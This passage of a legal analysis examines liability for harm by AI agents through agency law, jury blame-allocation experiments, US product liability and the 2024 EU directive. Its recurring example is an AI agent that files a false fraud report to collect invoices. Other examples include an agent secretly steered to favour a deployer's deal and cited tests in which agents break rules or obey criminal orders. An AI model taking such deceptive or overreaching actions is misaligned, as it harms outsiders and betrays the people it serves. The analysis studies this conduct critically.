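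The rule would not protect users much either, because a deployer that pays the whole award can recover the user's share from the user, including any fault the jury shifted there from the AI. The rule would also make careless users liable for the whole award. If the deployer were a failed start-up and the invoice firm had good insurance, the customer could collect her entire loss from the firm even if the jury had given it only 10% of the fault. A rule that assigned the AI's share to the deployer, as courts assign an employee's share to the employer, would address the shift in blame more directly, but courts would first have to decide whose agent the AI was.

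The experiment also doesn't show that AI cases need their own exception. It had no version in which a person or an ordinary machine did the damage and was then removed from the case. Jurors might spread blame in the same way when a driver has fled or a contractor has immunity from lawsuits. If they do, the argument for joint and several liability is the long-standing one that victims shouldn't bear the loss when a defendant can't pay, which applies just as well outside AI.

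Nguyen and colleagues based their leakage figures on 97 judgments by 74 people, a small sample for drafting a law. All participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey gave up. Some people put off by the survey's arithmetic and reading questions would presumably serve on a real jury. Participants read one paragraph per story, heard no witnesses or lawyers, and did not have to persuade anyone else. Discussion could correct a juror who shifts the AI's blame to the victim, or it could spread that juror's view to the others.

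The reading check also gave participants answers to questions that a trial would have to settle. In the deleted-records story, for example, they read that the company had no duty to check who owned the data. This makes the judgments easier to compare but removes much of what the parties would argue about. In every story, one company both developed and deployed the AI, so the results can't show whether blame for a badly trained model would fall on a company that only offered it to customers.

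Unlike the four victims in the stories, the customer in the invoice case did nothing to cause her loss. Jurors might hesitate to move any of the AI's share to her, and scaling up everyone's share would leave hers at zero. If jurors did move one percentage point to her, it would cost her $1,000 in most states, but it could cost her the full $100,000 in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia or Washington, D.C.

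## What does agency law say when an agent misreads or exceeds its instructions?

A court would have to decide whether the AI agent in the invoice case was working for the firm, the deployer or both before it could treat the agent like an employee. Agency law covers such questions when people act for others. A *legal agent* is someone who acts on behalf of a *principal*, which can be a person or a company. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote the standard American summary of these rules, the *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). Courts often follow it but don't have to.

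Software does not count as a legal agent under these rules, but they are relevant because they show how courts handle vague instructions from one person to another, and because lawyers who write about AI agents borrow heavily from them.

### Assent, control and loyalty

Under section 1.01 of the Restatement, agency arises when a principal shows that it wants someone to act on its behalf and under its control, and that person agrees to do so. The principal does not have to watch the work, as long as it can still give instructions, check the results and end the arrangement.

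A legal agent owes the principal loyalty in everything connected with the job. Riedl and Desai give the example of a buyer sent to get 100 widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000. The buyer can't bill the principal for $10,000 and keep the difference, even if the instructions didn't forbid it. Loyalty therefore fills many gaps in a principal's instructions, but it does little to protect outsiders, since a debt collector could be loyal to the firm and still treat its customers badly.

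### What a vague order permits

*Actual authority* is what the principal has allowed the legal agent to do. Under section 2.02, it covers what the principal's words or conduct state or imply, plus the steps needed to achieve the principal's aims, as the legal agent reasonably understands them at the time. The legal agent must actually believe that the principal would agree, and that belief must be reasonable.

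Open Casebook, a site for free law textbooks, gives the example of a mechanic asked to repair some brakes. The mechanic doesn't need the owner's permission for each turn of the wrench, but the request clearly doesn't authorise opening a research laboratory for new braking technology. Ordering parts falls somewhere in between.

Even an agent's routine acts can bind the principal to unwelcome terms. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which roofers opened shingle packages printed with the manufacturer's terms. The court held that those terms bound the homeowners who had hired the roofers.

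Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, discuss a vaguer order. At 3 p.m. a boss hands an assistant a document that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m., says it is urgent and picks up the phone. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to choose FedEx, because the boss stressed the urgency and set no budget. If so, the boss would have to repay the full $150.

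In an earlier version of the example, by the same two researchers, the boss sets a limit of $100, so an assistant who spends $150 has to pay the extra $50. Agency law therefore gives principals a reason to write better instructions, since a few more words can spare them a cost. A principal who leaves the choice open has to accept any reasonable choice, including one they later regret.

A vague order mostly gives the agent more choice among ordinary methods. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) discusses a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website from a $100,000 investment. The order leaves open which site to use, what to sell and how to find customers. A human agent given the same order would have to infer sensibly what the principal wanted, and would sometimes have to ask. But a principal who must answer every question might as well do the work.

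A human collector told to "get our overdue invoices paid by Friday" could reasonably phone late payers, send stern letters or offer a short extension. Filing a false fraud report against a customer who owed nothing would fall outside the collector's actual authority, even though nobody had ruled it out, because the collector could not reasonably believe that the firm wanted it.

The answer changes if the firm's ledger wrongly lists the customer as a debtor. A collector who trusts the ledger and sends her a reminder is doing what the firm asked, and the mistake is the firm's.

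### What an outsider can rely on

Suppose a boss tells an assistant to spend no more than $100 on a courier, and the assistant books one for $150. If the assistant normally books couriers on the company's account and the courier doesn't know about the limit, the company would have to pay the full bill. It could then try to recover the extra $50 from the assistant.

The courier can rely on *apparent authority*. Under section 2.03, a legal agent has it when an outsider reasonably believes that the principal authorised the act and the belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. Here, the company had let the assistant use its account, but the assistant's own claim to be in charge would not have been enough.

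Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* argues that agency law lets principals act through others but makes them bear the consequences of that choice. In the courier example, the company gains from not having to book every delivery itself, so it also bears the risk that the assistant will overspend. An outsider who had to check every private instruction from the company would probably refuse to deal with assistants at all.

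### Two recruiters and their promises

Two cases about farm and factory workers show how far this protection goes. In *Castillo v. Case Farms of Ohio, Inc* (1999), Judge Justice decided a claim by migrant workers against a chicken-processing plant in Winesburg, Ohio. According to Casebriefsco's summary of the case, the plant had used a temporary employment agency to recruit people in Texas. The agency usually gave recruits free transport to Ohio and $20 for the journey.

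The jobs, housing and transport did not match what the workers had been promised. They slept on the floors of bare houses, sometimes with a dozen or more others, and rode to work in overcrowded vans with wooden boards for seats. Two slept outside to escape the smell of sewage leaking into their apartment.

Case Farms denied responsibility for the housing and for any promises the agency had made, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Revolt over conditions at poultry plants*. By then, the agency no longer existed. The court held that authority to do something includes authority "to do all things proper, usual, and necessary" to do it. As Desai and Riedl summarise the result, authority to recruit workers for the plant included authority to arrange their housing and transport because the plant was remote. The company had left those matters to its recruiter, so it could not deny responsibility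 for the recruiter's arrangements.

Judge Easterbrook (2007), in *Reyes, Daniel v. Remington Hybrid*, reached the opposite result on a similar promise. A recruiter named Zarate promised two families in Texas free housing and six to eight weeks of full-time work in Indiana cornfields. They got dilapidated housing and about 20 hours of work a week for five weeks. But Zarate's contract with Remington, the seed company, denied him any power to promise housing, so he had no actual authority to do it. He had no apparent authority either, because Remington had said and done nothing to make the families believe him.

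*Reyes* also differed from *Castillo* because the families never argued that free housing was necessary for recruiting farm workers, and the court might have seen the matter differently if they had. Still, the explicit limit in the contract helped Remington, whereas silence did not help Case Farms. Outsiders can usually hold a principal to an agent's reasonable use of the discretion the principal left open, but they have less protection when the principal has removed that discretion without telling them and has never dealt with them.

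The customer in the invoice case has a different complaint from either group of workers. Nobody promised her anything, so her claim depends on tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence and defamation.

### When a principal pays for a tort

Sections 7.03 to 7.08 set out several routes from a legal agent's tort to the principal's money. Four could matter to the customer.

- *Authorised acts.* The principal is liable if the act was within the legal agent's actual authority, or if the principal approved it afterwards.
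- *Careless choice or supervision.* The principal is liable for its own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising the legal agent. Open Casebook imagines a pizza shop that hires a driver it knows to enjoy driving blindfolded.
- *Acts of employees.* An employer is liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their jobs, however careful the employer was.
- *Apparent authority.* The principal is liable if the legal agent uses apparent authority to commit or hide a tort. In Open Casebook's example, a shop tells customers that someone will help sell a bicycle, and that person lies about what it is made of.

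An employer can be liable for acts that an employee had no actual authority to commit. Under section 7.07, employees leave the scope of their employment only when they follow an independent course of conduct that they don't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A human employee who lied to a bank to frighten a customer into paying would have exceeded any reasonable reading of the order, but the firm would probably still be liable because the employee was trying to collect its money.

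The employer would probably have to pay even if its staff handbook said "never contact a customer's bank". An explicit limit can protect a principal against an unauthorised promise, as it did in *Reyes*, but gives much weaker protection against an employee's tort. When the agent is human, the quality of the instructions often determines whether the principal or the agent bears a loss, but much less often whether an injured outsider is compensated.

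The rule covers only employees, whom section 7.07 defines as legal agents whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how they do the work. A principal generally isn't liable in this way for an independent contractor, such as an outside collection agency. The wording may change, because the American Law Institute's members have approved, subject to amendments, a newer draft on vicarious liability in *Torts Concluding Provisions* (2025).

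### Applying the routes to the invoice case

The table treats the AI agent as if it were a person, and takes the firm and then the deployer as its principal.

| Route | Firm as principal | Deployer as principal |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised act | Unlikely, unless it learned of the report and approved it | Unlikely, unless its standing instructions encouraged such reports |
| Careless choice or supervision | Possible, for example if it had ignored an earlier false report | More likely, since it gave the agent access to the bank's fraud page |
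| Employee's act | The agent was collecting the firm's debts, but the firm had little control over how | The deployer controlled much of how the agent worked, but the debts were not its own |
| Apparent authority | Likely, if the bank thought the report came from the firm | Unlikely, if the bank had never heard of the deployer |

The customer's safest claim is that the company chose or supervised the agent carelessly. That would be ordinary negligence by the company itself, so she doesn't need to persuade a court that software can be anyone's legal agent. The choice of model clearly matters, because the models Li and colleagues tested varied widely in their rule-breaking. A deployer can run such tests before it gives an agent access to a bank's website, though small firms usually lack the means to do so. They can still read what the agent has sent and stop using it after a false report.

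Employer liability is harder to apply because it depends on one company both wanting the work done and directing how it is done. With a hosted AI agent, the firm using it supplies the goal, while the deployer supplies the tools, the permissions and most of the instructions.

A human collection agency is probably the closest comparison. A client gives the agency a list of debts, and the agency's employees decide how to pursue them. If a collector defames someone, the agency is liable as the employer. The client usually is not, unless it authorised the statement or chose the agency carelessly. On this comparison, the deployer would be liable for the false fraud report, and the firm's seven-word request would matter only if it was itself careless.

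A deployer could object that a collection agency knows its clients and agrees to collect the debts owed to them, whereas a company that offers a general-purpose agent may not know that anyone is using it to collect invoices. The objection is reasonable if the firm using the agent set it up itself, with its own permissions and rules. It is weaker if the product was sold specifically for collecting debts, or if the deployer gave every user's agent access to bank forms without asking what it was for.

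Apparent authority works differently here than in a contract case, because the bank believed the report but the customer suffered the loss. She may still have a claim, since apparent authority also covers defamation, in which someone lies to one person about another. Her claim would be against the firm if the agent used the firm's name and account, and it could be against the deployer if the report went out under the deployer's name.

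### Companies that steer the agent from behind

An AI agent may serve both the firm and the deployer, though the table treats them as alternatives. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450, and buys it at $450 because the deployer has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, and the user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed.

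Kolt observes that profit-making companies build the most advanced AI agents, and that we can't assume these agents put users first. An agent might, for instance, use one customer's confidential information to train a new model or write personalised advertising.

These examples concern harm to the user, but hidden steering can also harm third parties. Suppose the deployer keeps a tenth of everything its agents collect and gives them standing instructions to recover as much as possible. The agent that sent the false fraud report would then have been earning money for both the deployer and the firm.

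The law has several names for such arrangements between people. Two principals who appoint the same legal agent for one job are *coprincipals*. A legal agent can also appoint a *subagent*, and is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If the firm hired the deployer to collect its debts and the deployer assigned the work to a person, that person might be a subagent. Kolt points out that it is often unclear which label fits, and that the deployer may just be a service provider and not an agent at all.

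The customer would benefit most from the first label, because she could then seek compensation from both companies. But she has to find out that the deployer exists. If the emails carried only the firm's name, she may not learn about the standing instructions until after she sues.

Agency law has rules about hidden principals. A human who makes a contract without revealing that they are acting for someone else becomes a party to it, so the outsider always has someone to hold to the contract. Under section 2.06, a hidden principal also can't rely on secret limits to the legal agent's authority that an outsider would not have expected. Neither rule transfers easily, because an AI agent that conceals its principal can't become a party to a contract in its principal's place, and the customer made no contract with anyone.

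### Can software be an agent at all?

Kleinberger (2011), who wrote a textbook on agency law, states that a machine or computer program can't be a legal agent, even when it acts as an intermediary. Desai and Riedl give the main reason, which is that agency begins with an agreement and software can't agree to act for anyone.

An AI agent's lack of consent matters less to an outsider than to a principal. A legal agent's agreement explains why the agent owes the principal loyalty and obedience, but not why a company should pay for the harm it causes by working through someone else. Dalley's account bases that liability on the principal's choice to use an agent, and a firm that activates an AI agent has made a similar choice. Apparent authority doesn't strictly require an agreement either. Section 2.03 covers "an agent or other actor", so a company can be bound by someone it never appointed if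 it created the impression that it had.

A second objection is that software is not a legal person. Kolt explains that principals and legal agents must be individuals, organisations, governments or other entities that can hold rights and take on obligations. An AI agent can do neither, so it owes no duties.

Human agents don't always have full legal capacity, though. Under section 3.05 of the Restatement, any person can ordinarily act for another, and the person's capacity affects only what that person owes. A shop may have to honour a sale made by its 15-year-old assistant, even if it would be hard to hold the assistant to their own contract. The power to commit a principal therefore doesn't depend on the ability to bear liability. This only weakens the objection, because the AI agent, unlike a 15-year-old, isn't a person.

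An agent's inability to pay may even be a reason to hold the principal liable. In *Reyes*, the families won a judgment of more than $100,000 against Zarate but never expected to collect much of it. Easterbrook held that Remington was also their employer under federal wage law. One of his reasons was that a contractor with no money at risk may be tempted to cheat, while the company that hires him can choose someone solvent, hold back part of his pay or demand a bond. An AI agent has no money, and Kolt quotes Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's observation that robots "don't necessarily care about money". But the court in *Reyes* relied on a statute with an unusually broad definition of employment, and no such statute covers the false fraud report.

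A third objection is that employers are liable for their employees' torts, and software can't commit a tort if it owes no duties. A court could avoid this problem by asking whether the same act would have been a tort if a person had done it. The Restatement already applies a similar test to authorised acts, where the principal can be liable for conduct that would have been a tort if the principal had done it personally. Similarly, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin want courts to treat AI programs as if the programs intended the foreseeable results of their actions.

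Desai and Riedl dislike this approach because they worry that talking about software as if it had intentions will encourage people to treat it as a legal person, one that has its own rights and can shield its owners from liability. Ayres and Balkin don't want that result, since their main concern is which humans and companies should answer for the AI. But a company could try to exploit the language to avoid liability.

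Even if courts accepted software as a legal agent, it might not be an employee. It has no job contract, wages or working hours, though the lack of wages doesn't rule it out, since section 7.07 expressly covers people who work for nothing. The test is control over how the work gets done. A deployer can control software more closely than most employers can control their staff, for example by blocking a tool, rewriting the standing instructions overnight or requiring approval for every message. But neither the deployer nor the developer can reliably predict what a given instruction will make the agent do.

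### Air Canada's chatbot

In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could get a discount, which the airline then refused to give him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in 2024 by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives. The tribunal took this to mean that "the chatbot is a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted in Desai and Riedl).

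Air Canada's argument was strange even on its own terms, because the airline would ordinarily have been liable for what a human employee told customers. The tribunal rejected the argument and found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. Because the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, it didn't have to decide whether software can be a legal agent.

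*Moffatt*, often cited as proof that companies must answer for their AI, was an easy case. One company ran the chatbot, gave it its task and benefited from it, and the customer relied on what that company told him. The invoice case involves separate companies and a customer who didn't rely on anything. *Moffatt* is also a Canadian small-claims decision, so it doesn't bind American courts. It does suggest that a judge who wants to hold a company to its software's statements can do so without deciding what the software is.

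### Using agency law as a guide

Kolt agrees with Desai and Riedl that courts can't simply apply agency law to AI agents, but that it is still a useful guide to what can go wrong. They disagree about how much new law and technology the problem requires.

Principals usually control human agents by rewarding, monitoring and suing them. Kolt doubts that these methods will work on AI agents that don't respond to money, make decisions nobody can fully explain, and act too fast and too often for people to monitor. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure, including rules on liability.

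Desai and Riedl think existing technology already limits much of what an AI agent can do wrong. An agent usually acts through *APIs*, the interfaces that let one program make requests of another, and the program receiving a request can refuse it. An agent told to buy two pints of blueberries can't do so unless the shop's system accepts the order. Online shops and card companies have decades of experience checking orders from strangers, and they can apply the same checks to AI agents.

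This is more reassuring for the shop, which can protect itself, than for the customer in the invoice case. Her bank's program received the false report, and the bank might have saved her the $100,000 by asking for proof before acting on it. But only the firm, the deployer and the bank had any control over the exchange.

Desai and Riedl also criticise Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals and neglecting outsiders. This is only partly fair, because Kolt does discuss the interests of other people affected by AI agents, including society at large. When Desai and Riedl discuss outsiders themselves, they mostly mean people who make contracts and need to know who will pay. Neither they nor Kolt say much about people who never dealt with the agent.

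Riedl and Desai's training proposals could still affect her. In their earlier paper, they want developers to teach AI agents loyalty to the user and openness about whom they represent, as part of being honest and harmless. Loyalty alone might make things worse for her, since a more loyal agent could pursue the firm's money more aggressively. Openness would help, because if the fraud report had named the firm, the deployer and the AI agent that wrote it, the bank would have had more reason to check it, and she would have known whom to sue.

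## When is a harmful AI agent a defective product?

The customer in the invoice case may not need to prove whose agent the software was. If an AI agent is a *product* and has a *defect*, she could try to sue its maker under *strict liability*, where a company can owe compensation even if it took reasonable care. Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that in the United States anyone harmed by a product, not just the buyer, can bring a claim against any company in the supply chain.

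Even so, her claim would probably fail in both the United States and the European Union, because she lost only money. Product liability mainly covers injuries and damage to property, so a small change in the facts can change the outcome.

### Three kinds of defect

Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads Courts Reimagine Product Liability for the Digital Age* uses the example of a soda bottle that explodes while someone is putting it in the fridge. If only that bottle was cracked, it had a *manufacturing defect*, because it wasn't the bottle the company meant to make. If the company chose glass too thin for the pressure, every bottle has a *design defect*. If the bottles are safe only when cold and the label doesn't say so, they have a *warning defect*.

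Manufacturing defects are probably rare in AI agents, since all users of a product usually get the same software. A corrupted update that reached only a few users would qualify. A court would more naturally treat the false fraud report as a design problem, because it came from the same model and settings as thousands of harmless reminders. A lawyer might still compare one bad run to the one cracked bottle, because an agent can respond differently to the same request on different days, a weakness that Gabison and Xian call instability.

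A warning claim would be difficult for the customer. In Florida, people who never read a product's warnings, or who already knew of the danger, can't blame their injury on a poor warning. The main American decision on AI and product liability, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), concerns a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots that played fictional characters. His mother said she would have kept him off the app if she had known its dangers, and Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled that this was enough for the warning claim to go ahead.

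The deployer would have given any warning to the firm, not the customer, so she would have to show that the firm would have read it and used the agent differently. That is hard to prove when the firm is a small business that clicked through the terms of service.

### Would a confirmation step have been a better design?

Many American courts judge a design by the *risk-utility test*, which weighs a product's dangers against its usefulness. The person suing usually has to identify a *reasonable alternative design*, a change that would have prevented or reduced the harm without making the product much more expensive or less useful. Some courts instead, or also, consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Gabison and Xian point out that comparing alternatives makes the inquiry resemble negligence. The main difference is that the court judges the product rather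 than the care taken in making it.

The obvious alternative for the invoice agent is a confirmation step, in which the firm approves a message before the agent sends it. Whether that is reasonable depends on which messages need approval. Suppose the deployer's agents send a million messages a month across all users. A thousand of those messages go to banks, and one of the thousand is a false report that costs someone $100,000. The table also assumes that users would catch half of all false reports and that their time is worth $30 an hour.

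| | Approve every message | Approve only messages to banks |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to approve | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Time for each | 30 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Users' time per month | About 8,300 hours | About 83 hours |
| Cost of that time | $250,000 | $2,500 |
| Average loss prevented per month | $50,000 | $50,000 |

With these invented figures, requiring users to approve every message costs five times what it saves, while requiring approval only for messages to banks saves twenty times what it costs. Approving every message would also remove much of the reason for using an agent, and users who face hundreds of requests a week would soon approve them without reading them. Approving only bank messages would cause some delay, for example when an agent working overnight has to wait until morning.

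The deployer could object that a rule about banks looks obvious only after the accident, since no list of forbidden acts is complete. That objection is good against a rule about banks alone, but weaker against a rule that the agent needs approval before it accuses anyone of a crime, or before it writes to anyone except the customer who supposedly owes the money. Those rules would also cover a message to the customer's employer, though they would cause more interruptions.

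The customer would also have to show that the confirmation step would have stopped this particular report. If the screen only said "Continue to next collection step?", the firm's owner would probably have clicked yes. If it showed the accusation and the customer's name, the owner might have noticed that this customer owed nothing. The content of the approval screen is therefore part of the design too.

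Other alternatives don't depend on the user's attention. The deployer could have blocked the agent from banks' fraud pages altogether. This would take little away from a debt-collection product, since a firm that really suspected fraud could file the report itself. The deployer could also have chosen a model that broke fewer rules in tests like those by Li and colleagues. It might reply that the safer model was too expensive or wasn't yet available when it built the product.

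### Wrong uses that a maker should expect

A maker has to guard against *foreseeable misuse*, meaning wrong uses that it should expect. People stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective even though the maker intended it for sitting. The maker doesn't have to plan for someone who uses the chair to jack up a car.

The firm's request to "get our overdue invoices paid by Friday" was hardly misuse. Companies sell AI agents to people who don't want to spell out every step, so short, vague requests are the normal way to use them. Turning off a confirmation step because it is annoying comes closer to misuse, but a deployer that offers that option should expect people to use it.

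A company can foresee that a user will order its agent to commit a crime, such as filing a false report, though this is plainly misuse and the deployer would say that the crime was the user's. The crime is especially foreseeable if the company's own tests have shown that the agent obeys such orders, as the developer's tests did in Carro and Lagnado's fourth study. A company that ignores the results also risks *punitive damages*, an extra award meant to punish. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) lists situations in which courts have awarded them in product cases, such as when a company knew that its product was dangerous and gave no warning, or knew of an increased risk and didn't study it properly.

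To hold a company liable for a misuse it foresaw, the victim must still show that a reasonable design would have prevented the harm. One such design is an agent that checks a fraud accusation against the ledger and refuses to send it if the customer has paid.

A Florida lawsuit may show how far this duty extends to outsiders. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in May 2026, the estate of a man killed in a mass shooting at Florida State University is suing the accused gunman and OpenAI. According to Rinkerman, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave the gunman information about weapons and the busiest time on campus. The alleged design defects are that ChatGPT kept taking part in such conversations and had no proper way to alert a human. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss three lawsuits over the shooting.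 The company argues that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product.

### Is AI software a product in American law?

American product liability law developed around physical objects. The American Law Institute's restatement of that law defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially. It also includes other things, such as electricity, if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way. Courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products. In one case that Conway cites, a mother claimed that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. The court rejected her product liability claim because the alleged harm came from the game's ideas.

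In *Garcia*, the mother complained that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product for claims about features like these, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. She reasoned that conversations may have harmed the boy, but the alleged design defects made those conversations possible.

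One decision she discussed, *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), is closer to the invoice case. A person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the ride-hailing company's app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial court treated the app as a product, although the injured person wasn't using it. Florida's highest court had already extended strict liability to bystanders a maker could expect its product to injure.

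Conway's distinction should help people harmed by AI agents, because much of what agents do isn't expression. Deleting a neighbour's files or paying the wrong person is an act, even if the agent produces text to do it. A false fraud report is harder to classify, since it harms the customer through its content. She would have a stronger complaint about the agent's access to the bank's fraud page and the lack of any approval step than about the report's wording.

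*Garcia* is still a weak precedent. Conway was deciding whether the case could continue, so she had to assume the mother's allegations were true. No jury decided whether the app was defective. Rinkerman reports that the parties announced a settlement in January 2026, which ended the case before an appeals court could review Conway's reasoning.

Later cases haven't settled the question. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court brought together twelve lawsuits against OpenAI in February 2026. The coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), is procedural and doesn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that, in another case, Google argues a chatbot's outputs are too dynamic for product claims. That argument is stronger against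 complaints about a particular answer than against complaints about a missing safeguard, because the safeguard is missing for every user.

In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports. The verdict doesn't establish that such features are products, because a company can also be negligent in designing a service. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes *Garcia* as part of a wider trend in which courts look at how software works and how its maker designed it. The trend seems to favour victims, but unless Congress passes a statute that settles the matter, a victim can't be sure that her state's courts will follow it.

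Some lawyers think product liability is a poor fit for AI agents. Gabison and Xian suggest that agents become more like services as they become more autonomous, so negligence, perhaps combined with vicarious liability, may suit them better. The customer would then again have to work out who, if anyone, employed the agent. They also present the opposing argument that users often can't tell whether an agent is defective and couldn't fix it if they knew, so the supplier can usually prevent accidents more cheaply. This argument is even stronger for outsiders, who can't inspect the agent or decide not to use it.

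### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) avoids the American dispute by defining software as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, while older products remain under a 1985 directive. Member states must write the rules into national law and generally can't give victims more or less protection than the directive does. An agent offered for free is covered if a company supplies it commercially, but free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity is not.

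Article 4 defines *manufacturer* broadly, to include a company that develops a product, has someone else design or make it, or presents itself as the maker by putting its name on it. A deployer that sells an agent under its own brand is therefore a manufacturer even if it trained no model. A company that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer, so the firm in the invoice case could be one if it had built its own collection agent. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, the victim can also claim compensation from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the Union.

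A user can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then putting it into service. Unless safety legislation sets another threshold, a modification counts as substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer hadn't foreseen and also creates or increases a danger. Typing a request into an agent would hardly qualify, but converting a bookkeeping agent into one that controls factory machinery might.

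Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that legislation requires. Because the article refers to "a person" rather than a buyer or user, the expectations of outsiders may count too. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning after its release and its likely interaction with other products. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. The victim doesn't have to propose an alternative design, although a cheap safeguard that the company left out would presumably help her case.

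The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the European Union's directive makes this easier. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose what it knows. Article 10 then requires the court to presume a defect if she shows any of the following:

- the company failed to disclose relevant evidence when it had to;
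- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage while someone was using the product in a foreseeable way, or under ordinary circumstances.

If she establishes a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. When technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

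The rule for complex cases may be the most useful one for victims of AI agents. An agent that sends a false report to collect a debt hasn't obviously malfunctioned the way a failed brake has. It pursued its goal too far, and a company could argue that it worked as designed. Few victims could explain why the agent sent the report.

The company has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may keep or adopt stricter rules on this point. Researchers have published tests in which agents break rules to reach their targets, so a company would struggle to call that tendency undiscoverable, even if nobody had predicted a false fraud report. The company also can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the defect came from software or updates it controlled.

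### Why losing money is usually not enough

The customer's European claim fails because the lost $100,000 didn't result from any of the kinds of damage listed in Article 6 of the EU Product Liability Directive. The article covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Only people can claim for such damage, so a company that an agent harms has no claim of its own under the directive.

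American courts reach a similar result through the *economic loss rule*, which generally prevents people from using product liability to recover purely financial losses. In many states, a related rule also limits negligence claims by strangers, so the customer's ordinary negligence claim is less secure than its five elements suggest. One reason for these rules is that financial losses spread. If the bank froze her account, her suppliers and employees might lose money too, and without such rules a company could owe compensation to people it had never heard of. That reason applies less well to the customer, since the agent's report was about her.

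The table assumes that the agent is defective and compares her case with some variations.

| What the agent does | Claim under the EU directive? | Claim under American product liability? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the false report, which costs her $100,000 | No | Generally no |
| Deletes her business records | No | Uncertain, because a court may not treat data as property |
| Deletes her family photos | Yes | Uncertain, for the same reason |
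| Publishes her family photos | No, because nothing is destroyed or corrupted | Unlikely, though she may have a privacy claim |
| Cancels her pharmacy delivery, which puts her in hospital | Yes | Yes, if the court treats the agent as a product |

The neighbour in the deleted-records story by Nguyen and colleagues would have no European product claim either, because he lost business data. Someone whose holiday photos were on the same server would have one, even if the photos were worth far less than the records. The award might be limited to the cost of recovering the photos, plus compensation for distress if national law allows it.

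The European Union's directive also covers financial losses that result from qualifying damage. In the pharmacy version, the customer could claim the earnings she lost while in hospital. If the frozen bank account caused a medically recognised depression, she could claim for the illness and for work she missed because of it. She still couldn't claim the original $100,000, because the fraud report, not the illness, caused that loss.

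The customer may have better claims outside product liability, which the directive leaves intact. She could sue for defamation over a false accusation of fraud, for example. Claims Journal (2026) reports that a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, allowed the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to continue a defamation case against Google, whose Bard chatbot allegedly spread false accusations of sexual assault about him. But in an American defamation case, the customer would generally have to prove that a company was at fault, so she would lose the main advantage of strict liability.

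### When the user is also at fault

In the pharmacy version, the firm may also have been careless, for example if its owner saw the cancellation in the agent's log and did nothing. Suppose the customer loses €100,000, and a court finds the firm 70% at fault and the deployer 30%. Under several liability, the deployer would owe only €30,000.

The result is different under Article 13 of the European Union's directive, which doesn't reduce a company's liability to the victim when "an act or omission of a third party" also contributed to the damage. The firm is a third party here because it is neither the liable company nor the injured person. The deployer would owe the customer the full €100,000 and could then try to recover part of it from the firm under national law.

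However, Article 13 allows a court to reduce or even refuse compensation if the injured person, or anyone for whom she is responsible, was at fault. A court could do this if the customer had ignored a text message from the pharmacy about the cancellation. If the agent had instead put the firm's owner in hospital, the owner's careless instructions could reduce or rule out the owner's compensation.

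Under these rules, blame leakage could still reduce what the deployer owes the victim if a court shifted the AI's share of the blame onto the victim, but not if the court shifted it onto the user. However, Nguyen and colleagues tested ordinary people, and European countries mostly leave such cases to judges, so the findings may not apply there.

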